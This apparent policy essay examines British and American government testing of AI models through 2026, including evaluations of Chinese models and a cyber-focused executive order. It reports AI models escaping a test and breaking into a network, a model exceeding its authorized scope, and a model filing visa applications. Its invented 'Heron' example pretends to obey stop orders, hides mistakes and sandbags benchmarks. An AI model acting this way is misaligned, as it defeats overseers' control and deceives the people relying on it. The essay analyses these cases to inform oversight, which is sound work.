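For the second experiment, AISI wrote profiles of invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, and asked a language model to recommend a career for each. It then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. AISI chose career advice because it could affect what a person earns, an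 effect many earlier tests of bias had not tried to capture.

AISI had shown this work at the November 2023 summit where it was launched, and wrote that the demonstrations were meant to inform a broad audience, not to present robust research. It planned to build on the bias tests by studying how people actually use AI, but said it would pay particular attention to psychological effects and to what people come to believe. Three months later it published its first test results for individual models. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, these covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. By October 2024, AISI's description of its societal impacts work gave manipulation and unsafe advice as examples and no longer mentioned bias.

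AISI's published work on bias appears to have faded about a year before Kyle ruled it out. No post on its blog since February 2024 has had bias or discrimination as its stated subject. This timing supports Kyle's claim of continuity better than the founding documents did, since he was mostly excluding a topic the institute had already stopped publishing on. But the early experiments are further evidence against his department's claim that bias had never been a priority.

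The renaming still made a difference because it made the lapse in work on bias a matter of policy. Until February 2025 the societal impacts team could have returned to bias whenever it had the time, but afterwards ministers would have had to change their minds first. Bias, discrimination and privacy are not among the risks listed in the 2025 agenda or the Societal Resilience team's priorities. The team's interest in healthcare and justice might lead it to some of the same problems, since biased AI can do serious damage in both, but it has not said that it will look for them.

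AISI may have continued some work on bias in private. But it has less reason to keep this work secret than research on weapons, because learning that a chatbot gives poorer children different careers advice, for example, doesn't help anyone cause harm.

AISI judges other harms by their severity, but that only partly explains the omission. Steering one teenager away from diplomacy is not a catastrophe, but a popular model could give the same skewed advice to millions of people. The careers experiment needed only invented profiles and access to a model, so AISI could repeat it on the models that companies already let it examine before release, while diverting few staff from other work.

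## Whether US testing narrowed to cyberattack and foreign models

Research on misalignment continued in Britain under a security remit, despite fears that it would end. The American case is harder to judge because CAISI publishes much less than AISI, and because in June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, the leading role in deciding which models deserve the government's closest attention.

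The US institute started with broader aims. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it would work on reducing the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarking. Watermarks help people identify AI-generated content, so this was work on a societal harm. The 2025 remit had no equivalent. In his statement, Howard Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine the AI of America's adversaries.

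### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese AI at the end of September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan called for such work in July. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI". It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

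The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use and were far easier to hijack and jailbreak. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, and jailbreaks a model by wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

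The summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption as the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Only security is directly about danger. The other three matter to a government that wants its companies to win customers, and CAISI's remit included helping American technology abroad.

That is a reason for caution when CAISI finds that American products are better. The choice of models also affects the result. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek's R1, so any gap between them partly reflects the later release date. CAISI reduced this problem by including the newer V3.1. It also made the comparison of safeguards fairer by including gpt-oss, which has downloadable weights like DeepSeek's models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can put extra filters around it.

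The test for party narratives was in effect a test for political bias. CAISI could run it under a security remit because the suspected source of the bias was a foreign government. An American model could mislead its users just as badly, but that would be harder to call a threat from an adversary.

Later evaluations read less like a contest that the United States was bound to win. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was China's most capable when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that it was also the strongest Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

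Digital Today reported that V4 Pro performed at about the level of GPT-5 on nine benchmarks in five areas and scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. On the scale CAISI used in a later evaluation, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If the same scale applied here, 200 points would multiply the odds by about 3.2, so V4 Pro would have about a 76% chance of solving a task that Kimi K2.5 had a 50% chance of solving.

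CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But the model appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. NIST added that such safeguards matter little once people run the model on their own computers, where they can bypass them.

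Some of the evidence is limited. In the preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the cyber score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, while CAISI had tested the other models on more tasks in more areas. NIST acknowledged that this made the score less certain. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 15 percentage points either way.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies behind the test concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone had directed it to and given it access to the network.

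#### Misaligned behaviour

These findings concern what models can do, how well their safeguards work and whose views they repeat. The hijacking tests come closest to misalignment, since a hijacked agent does things its user never asked for, but it does them because an attacker has tricked it. A model that resisted every planted email could still be misaligned and, for example, lie about its own work without any attacker involved.

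CAISI's instruction to look for covert behaviour in adversaries' products could have widened its testing, because a tester looking for a back door might discover that a model had developed hidden aims that nobody intended. But the instruction covered only foreign products, so testers were less likely to discover such aims in an American model.

A benchmark that records only whether a model finished its task can also miss bad behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look fine even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which a check of every step would reveal. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

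#### The unpublished evaluations

The five evaluations described above covered seven Chinese models. CAISI had tested five of these models by May 2026, when it reported more than 40 evaluations in total. Even if each model counted as a separate evaluation, these five would make up less than an eighth of the total. Under the agreements of May 2026, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, could also take part in testing, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

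The published evaluations probably make CAISI's testing look more focused on China than it is. CAISI can download a Chinese model with open weights and publish what it finds without anyone's permission, but American companies give it unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets. Some of the private tests may have covered misalignment, and Anthropic, for one, gave CAISI enough access to test for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of CAISI's testing concerned foreign models, or whether it neglected misalignment.

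CAISI's other public work was mostly about methods. It started an initiative on standards for AI agents, worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing models while keeping data confidential, and agreed to help another federal agency evaluate AI that the government buys. NIST's list of CAISI updates also includes a review of how organizations monitor AI after release. These projects could help people who study misalignment as well as those who study misuse.

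The centre continued to publish some work of this kind after its test reports stopped. In October 2026, the centre, by then called CAISSI, and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often identified a question as risky but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

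DualChem is evidence that testing had not narrowed to cyberattacks alone, although the partnership behind it dates from February 2025, before CAISI got its new name and remit. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments on 24 November on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Both projects fit the 2025 remit, and both start from the risk that a person might misuse the model.

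### Executive Order 14409

The narrowing is clearer in the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model that the company kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The main provisions on testing, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), are as follows:

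- Agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The NSA's director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others from the defence department.
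- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can then give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.
- Nothing in these provisions authorizes a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

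The order does not define a covered frontier model beyond this. It also leaves unclear whether the NSA's director determines only the threshold or also whether each model meets it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director as responsible for deciding which models meet the threshold.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a smaller role. The Treasury, the defence department and the homeland security department lead the work and consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. The order does not name NIST among the bodies the NSA's director must consult on the determination. Part of model assessment has thus moved to a security agency, although CAISI stayed within NIST.

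Only cyber capability makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, so the order is even narrower than CAISI's 2025 remit. However, the order does not limit what agencies may test once they have access to a covered model. They could use the 30 days to study biological risks or misalignment, and a good hacking test might reveal misaligned behaviour by accident, as AISI's did.

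The order's section on crime is also aimed at human offenders. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. According to US senators' *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into another organization's network without being told to. The order's instruction to prosecutors fits such a case poorly, because nobody directed the models to attack.

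The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, saw the order as continuing an apparent move from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattack. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that the voluntary scheme could miss dangers if developers stayed out, the criteria were narrow, or the review was too short to find them.

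#### Supporters of a narrow test

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, defended the scheme's limits, writing that it should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to routine updates, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also confirmed that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. He argued that 30 calendar days would let companies do the review alongside their other preparations and release on time.

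There are also safety reasons for starting with hacking. Testers can measure hacking ability more reliably than honesty, and the danger was already real when Trump signed the order. A model that is good at hacking would also escape human control more easily, so a cyber threshold identifies some of the models whose misalignment would do the most damage.

How useful this threshold is depends on how closely hacking skill correlates with other dangers. An AI system that people have given access to bank accounts or medical records could cause harm without hacking into anything.

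#### How voluntary the scheme is

Critics doubted that companies could really stay out of the scheme. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer that refuses to hand over a model still can't refuse the label, which the NSA assigns using a test the developer may never see (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no legal penalty to the label, but it could still matter to customers or other officials.

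The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, went further and called the result a licensing system in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, what had happened to Anthropic gave OpenAI good reason to agree.

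If this is right, the government can delay a model despite the ban on licensing, and could in principle do so because the model was misaligned. But the Congressional Research Service describes the Anthropic case as one about advanced cyber capabilities, so even the strongest action of 2026 is weak evidence that the government is concerned about other risks.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The White House kept the framework private, so people outside the process did not know whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources expected the framework to set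 the rules for early access, covering matters already listed in the order, such as confidentiality and intellectual property.

One limit did become public. The White House told developers that the framework did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the same day Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

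This exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after release, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. The exemption may have added little risk in August if these models were still well behind, as Kimi K3's results suggest, but the risk will grow as they improve.

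The exemption also separated public from classified testing in the US. CAISI's public evaluations covered Chinese open-weight models, while the classified scheme was for closed models, and most of the companies known to take part were American. Someone who read only CAISI's reports would learn a lot about the faults of Chinese AI but little about those of American AI, even if the government privately knew more.

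In August, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). No extension has become public since. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the unknowns.

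Any wider concern with misalignment is just as hard to establish. A press article on the AI Now Institute's website said that, based on leaks, the framework did not seem to address many of the main AI safety worries. Leaks are a poor guide to a document's full contents, but the order didn't call for anything beyond cyber capability.

### NSPM-11 and the AI that agencies use

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which covers national security agencies' own use of AI and addresses control much more directly than the order does. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate lawfully. An AI system that deceives its operators or resists correction would fail this standard even if it were bad at hacking.

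The memorandum therefore weakens the claim that American security policy overlooks misalignment. Agencies have an interest in controlling their own tools, as defenders of security institutions argue. But the four adjectives don't specify an acceptable failure rate, so an agency would still need to choose a test and decide what result was good enough.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Defense One reports that they are to do so without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers. An official who wanted to spend six months looking for hidden misbehaviour would have to reconcile that with the instruction to move quickly.

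The NSA has the strongest conflict of interest, because its director decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking while the agency is itself a customer for models with that skill. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models". The agency was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. Kosiba promised that people would check whether the agency's use of AI was legal, but those checks would not show whether a model was aligned.

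### Two invented models

Suppose the classified benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and the threshold was 60. These numbers are invented, as are the two models below.

| | Falcon | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | 80 | 15 |
| Response to an order to stop | Stops | Sometimes pretends to stop |
| Honesty about its mistakes | Reports them | Hides them in 5% of jobs |
| Covered by the order | Yes | No |

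Falcon is dangerous if criminals use it, and the order deals sensibly with that risk. The government can examine Falcon for a month if the developer agrees, and hospitals and banks can then use it to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

The order doesn't cover Heron. If accountants and clinics used Heron for 20,000 jobs a day, it would hide mistakes in about 1,000 of them, and some of those mistakes could cost people money or harm their health. The developer could ask the government whether the order covers Heron, but the government would say no without considering Heron's dishonesty.

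A national security agency that wanted to adopt Heron should reject it under NSPM-11, if the agency noticed the problem. Rejecting it would protect the agency's work but not the accountants or the patients. CAISI could also test Heron under a voluntary agreement, though none of its public tasks clearly calls for such a test.

Deception can also make the hacking test unreliable. Suppose Heron could solve 80 tasks but recognized the benchmark and deliberately solved only 15. The NSA would then leave Heron uncovered, even though it is as skilled as Falcon and much less trustworthy. Anyone who relies on a cyber threshold therefore also has to test for misalignment, at least enough to know whether the score reflects the model's real ability.

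### GPT-6.1 Astra and the companies' own tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. This decision was close to the reverse of the order's approach, because OpenAI was concerned with how the model behaved when given a task, whereas the order's threshold concerns how well a model can hack.

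Sacks had written that the scheme was not for "incremental version numbers of existing models", which seems to describe GPT-6.1 Astra, though the model may well have been capable enough to be covered anyway. His reading has no legal force. But if officials share it, they could miss an update that behaves worse than its predecessor without being better at hacking.

The case also shows that alignment tests can lead to a practical decision, which answers the complaint that such risks are too speculative to test for. It is weaker evidence that companies can do without government testers, because OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and accepted the consequences of the delay. The executive order would not have stopped a competitor with the same results from releasing its model.

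The administration responded by asking companies to check themselves, and on 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord calls for internal controls that track alignment during training and deployment, a team to verify those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials and the companies later agreed that each company would hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

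The accord explicitly includes misalignment in American policy, but leaves the testing to the companies and the auditors they hire. It also describes alignment in security terms. The controls are to track alignment across cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. A signatory would have to act if Heron broke into a server, but could meet the accord's terms while Heron went on hiding mistakes in patients' records that it had permission to edit.

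## Who can check classified AI testing in the United States

To know whether the American government tests AI models well, people need either published results or an overseer with access to the secret ones. CAISI used to publish some of its results. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that officials told it to stop in June 2026.

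### The halt in publication

The officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

The Journal relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that many agencies were working closely together on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The halt is now well established, because the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the account of who ordered it still depends on the Journal's anonymous sources.

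These sources described a contest inside the administration over who should judge AI models. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for more emphasis on security, and the executive order was a victory for them. Some other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had spoken to officials about preserving CAISI's power, while David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

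If this account is right, the halt may have had as much to do with control over testing as with protecting secrets. CAISI's recent reports covered Chinese models that anyone could download, and it could have kept publishing while leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

The White House had already intervened in CAISI's public work. In May, officials told it to take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. A commercial press release service still carried what appears to be the same NIST announcement. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, but neither the Journal nor the Associated Press reported an official reason. His replacement resigned after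 a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The White House may have had a legitimate concern about a former Anthropic employee judging the models of Anthropic and its competitors, but it could have raised this before he started. A director who can lose the job within days, without a public explanation, is badly placed to publish findings the White House dislikes.

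The Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed its public assessments as of 8 November, though it had published other work, such as the DualChem benchmark. Officials may also have made exceptions for Chinese models, since CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 date from after its May announcement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST project, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. The public cannot learn from any of this how the government's tests of unreleased American models turned out.

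### Merve Hickok's critique

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, published the most detailed complaint about oversight two weeks after Trump signed the order. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted the security reason for classifying the benchmark. But she objected to giving an intelligence agency the final say over which models count as covered, with so little provision for anyone to check its decisions. She made three specific claims:

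- The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.
- It gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.
- Outsiders cannot use freedom of information requests to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results.

The first two claims are right about the order. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks that the order assigns to agencies, and none is a report to Congress or an audit. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order does not require public criteria or outside review, and gives developers no way to challenge a designation.

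Congress has passed oversight laws on information requests, audits and its own access to intelligence, and these apply even if an executive order does not mention them. Whether Hickok's complaint holds in practice therefore depends on what those laws allow. The table compares how they apply to CAISI, which is part of a civilian standards agency, and to the NSA.

| Check | CAISI, within NIST | NSA |
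|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Can withhold company secrets, classified material and internal advice, but must release the rest | Can also withhold almost anything about its activities, even if unclassified |
| Committees of Congress | House science committee and Senate commerce committee, mostly in public | Intelligence and armed services committees, with most intelligence hearings closed |
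| Audit and inspectors general | GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general | GAO, with limits on intelligence work, and inspectors general at the NSA and the Defense Department |
| Court review | Possible if a decision has legal consequences | Same basic rule, but the government can keep secret evidence out of court |

#### Freedom of information

If a journalist asks NIST for the results of a test on an American model, NIST has to search its records and release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. The developer would probably object that the results are confidential business information, and NIST might agree and withhold most of them. The journalist could then sue, and a judge would decide independently whether the exemption applied.

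If the journalist asked the NSA instead, the agency might refuse to say whether it had any such records. Under the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no other law requires it to disclose its functions or activities. After hackers attacked Google in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for records of its dealings with the company. The agency refused to confirm or deny that any existed, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012.

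Hickok's claim about information requests therefore overstates the law, but it is close to right about the benchmark. People can still send requests to the Treasury and to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which share the work but lack the NSA's special protection. Requesters might obtain unclassified letters about how the voluntary scheme runs, but would be very unlikely to obtain the threshold or a model's score.

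Hickok also feared that developers' own staff might not learn how their models had performed if the staff lacked security clearances. The order partly addresses this concern. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Biometric Update, but officials decide what is appropriate. Companies outside the process have even less information. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House did not even disclose when companies would start using its unpublished framework.

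#### Congress

The law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. If testing a company's model counts as an intelligence activity, the committees are entitled to hear about it even if the order doesn't say so. Whether it counts is uncertain, because the NSA would be examining a commercial product that the developer handed over voluntarily. The armed services committees could also ask about the testing, because the NSA is part of the defence department.

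Private briefings would let a few members of Congress question the NSA about its threshold, but those members couldn't tell voters, or colleagues writing AI laws on other committees, what they learned. The science and commerce committees have followed NIST's AI work for years but have no general authority over the NSA. Hickok's demand for an unclassified summary is strongest on this point, because every member could read one.

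CAISI's civilian status has not guaranteed Congress answers either. The Associated Press reported on Congress's questions about the centre's missing reports, but its article includes no explanation from the administration. The White House did not respond to the AP's own specific questions about the centre.

#### Auditors and inspectors general

The order does not mention the GAO, but the GAO's authority comes from statute, so it could still examine how agencies run the benchmarking scheme, including whether they apply the threshold consistently and whether the 30-day review leaves enough time. If an agency refused to hand over records, the GAO could normally sue, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president might have trouble justifying that designation for a test of an American company's chatbot.

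Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can see material that outsiders can't. The NSA's inspector general needs Senate confirmation and publishes unclassified versions of some findings. The defence secretary can block some investigations by the Defense Department's inspector general to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. The commerce secretary has no comparable power over the inspector general who covers NIST. An inspector general's independence depends on the president, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the one at the Defense Department.

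An auditor can check whether officials followed their own procedures. Judging whether a hacking benchmark measures the right skills is harder and would require technical staff with the necessary clearances.

#### Courts

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court if the decision is final and changes the company's rights or duties. The "covered" label may not qualify, because the order attaches no legal penalty to it. A customer who worried that the NSA had set the threshold too high would have an even weaker case, because courts require people who sue to show that the decision harmed them in particular. If a case went ahead, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

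Some of these obstacles also apply to CAISI. A member of the public would struggle to sue it for testing a model badly or for deciding not to publish the results.

#### What the civilian system had promised

Hickok contrasted the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders examine official decisions. That is a fair standard for a government that decides what may go on sale, but less suitable for describing what the United States has given up on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include all the leading companies.

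The institute sometimes published more than it had promised. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But publication was voluntary, so the White House could stop it in 2026 with an instruction. Moving authority to the NSA made disclosure less likely and harder to force, though the public had no right to it before the move.

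### The order to suspend Anthropic's model

Oversight matters most when the government acts on what it thinks a model can do. In June 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that the Congressional Research Service describes only as "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Accounts of the restriction differ. The research service refers to one model, but the Center for American Progress described export controls on two, Mythos and Fable. A Bloomberg article on NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

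Neither Bloomberg nor the research service cites a published decision that gives the government's evidence or the conditions for restoring access. The phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" indicates the type of danger but not how large it is. It could describe a model that finds software flaws slightly faster than its competitors, or one that can break into a bank's systems unaided. Officials could have stated the standard they applied without revealing how to use the model in an attack.

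Executive Order 14409 does not authorize compulsory licences, so they need another legal basis. If the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for controls of this kind, Anthropic had little chance of ordinary court review, because Congress exempted decisions under that act from the usual law on challenging agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. The act does let the senior member of either party on a responsible congressional committee demand information that the department obtained under it.

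The powers an agency uses can matter as much for oversight as whether it is an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, is not an intelligence agency, yet it could act against a company under a law that leaves less room for court review than an NSA designation might.

The suspension also gave other developers a reason to agree to informal requests, as the Center for American Progress argued in OpenAI's case. Such requests would be even harder for a court or committee to review.

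### The block on testing outside the United States

Foreign institutes that test the same models offer another check on American testing. AISI has been the most important, partly because it has continued to publish reports such as its investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The Trump administration temporarily cut off part of this work. In September, according to the Bloomberg report, it told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities considered them secure. As a result, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share the latest Mythos with AISI and gave it no explanation.

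Accounts differ on what the administration did. Bloomberg described a policy requiring prior White House approval. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report, described a request to developers about Britain's institute. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States. A published order would have settled whether companies had to comply and which countries it covered.

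The block has a reasonable security rationale. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is worth stealing, and each laboratory that holds a copy gives thieves another target. American officials might also want to warn their own banks and power companies before sharing a new model with anyone abroad. But AISI had already handled models that lacked safeguards. These reasons would more easily justify a temporary delay for a particular model than a general instruction to keep models from an ally's testers.

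By 11 October the administration had reversed the policy. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together, NDTV Profit reported. AISI resumed testing and examined models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Narayan was confident that Britain could test the latest models but said it had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology. His caution seems justified, since the administration imposed and lifted the block within about a month and could impose it again. Hickok had predicted in June that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI for their use. Without their own access, they would have to either accept an American judgement they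 could not check or do without the model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump gave a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, the job of coordinating federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump wrote that they would report directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*.

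The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its adoption started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", so misalignment is at least within its scope.

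The Force's powers seem mostly advisory. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They had no obvious legal penalty of their own to enforce this, although their home agencies have considerable powers.

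Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes studying whether the law should require such warnings. Until Congress passes such a law, a company that reports an incident does so voluntarily, to officials who also buy its products, investigate it or advise on restricting those products. The company could have a strong incentive to cooperate, but outsiders would not necessarily learn about the incident.

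The Force's main duty is to send Trump and Wiles a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. The newspaper's account of the charter includes no requirement that the Force publish the report or give it to Congress. The White House had released few details about the group.

Freedom of information requests might not help much because they apply only to agencies. In 1993, a federal appeals court ruled that a presidential task force on regulation, made up largely of cabinet members, was not an agency because it had no substantial authority of its own. If courts treated the Force the same way, its records could stay closed until at least five years after Trump left office. People could still ask Ferguson's or Kupor's agency for its own records.

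Advisory committees with outside members must normally hold open meetings and make their papers available, except for classified material. The science council ordinarily works under these rules, so its risk report may be the easiest part of the exercise to follow. The rules may not cover the Force, even though Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are taking part from outside government. An appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders bring a group of officials under the rules only if they have a vote or a veto.

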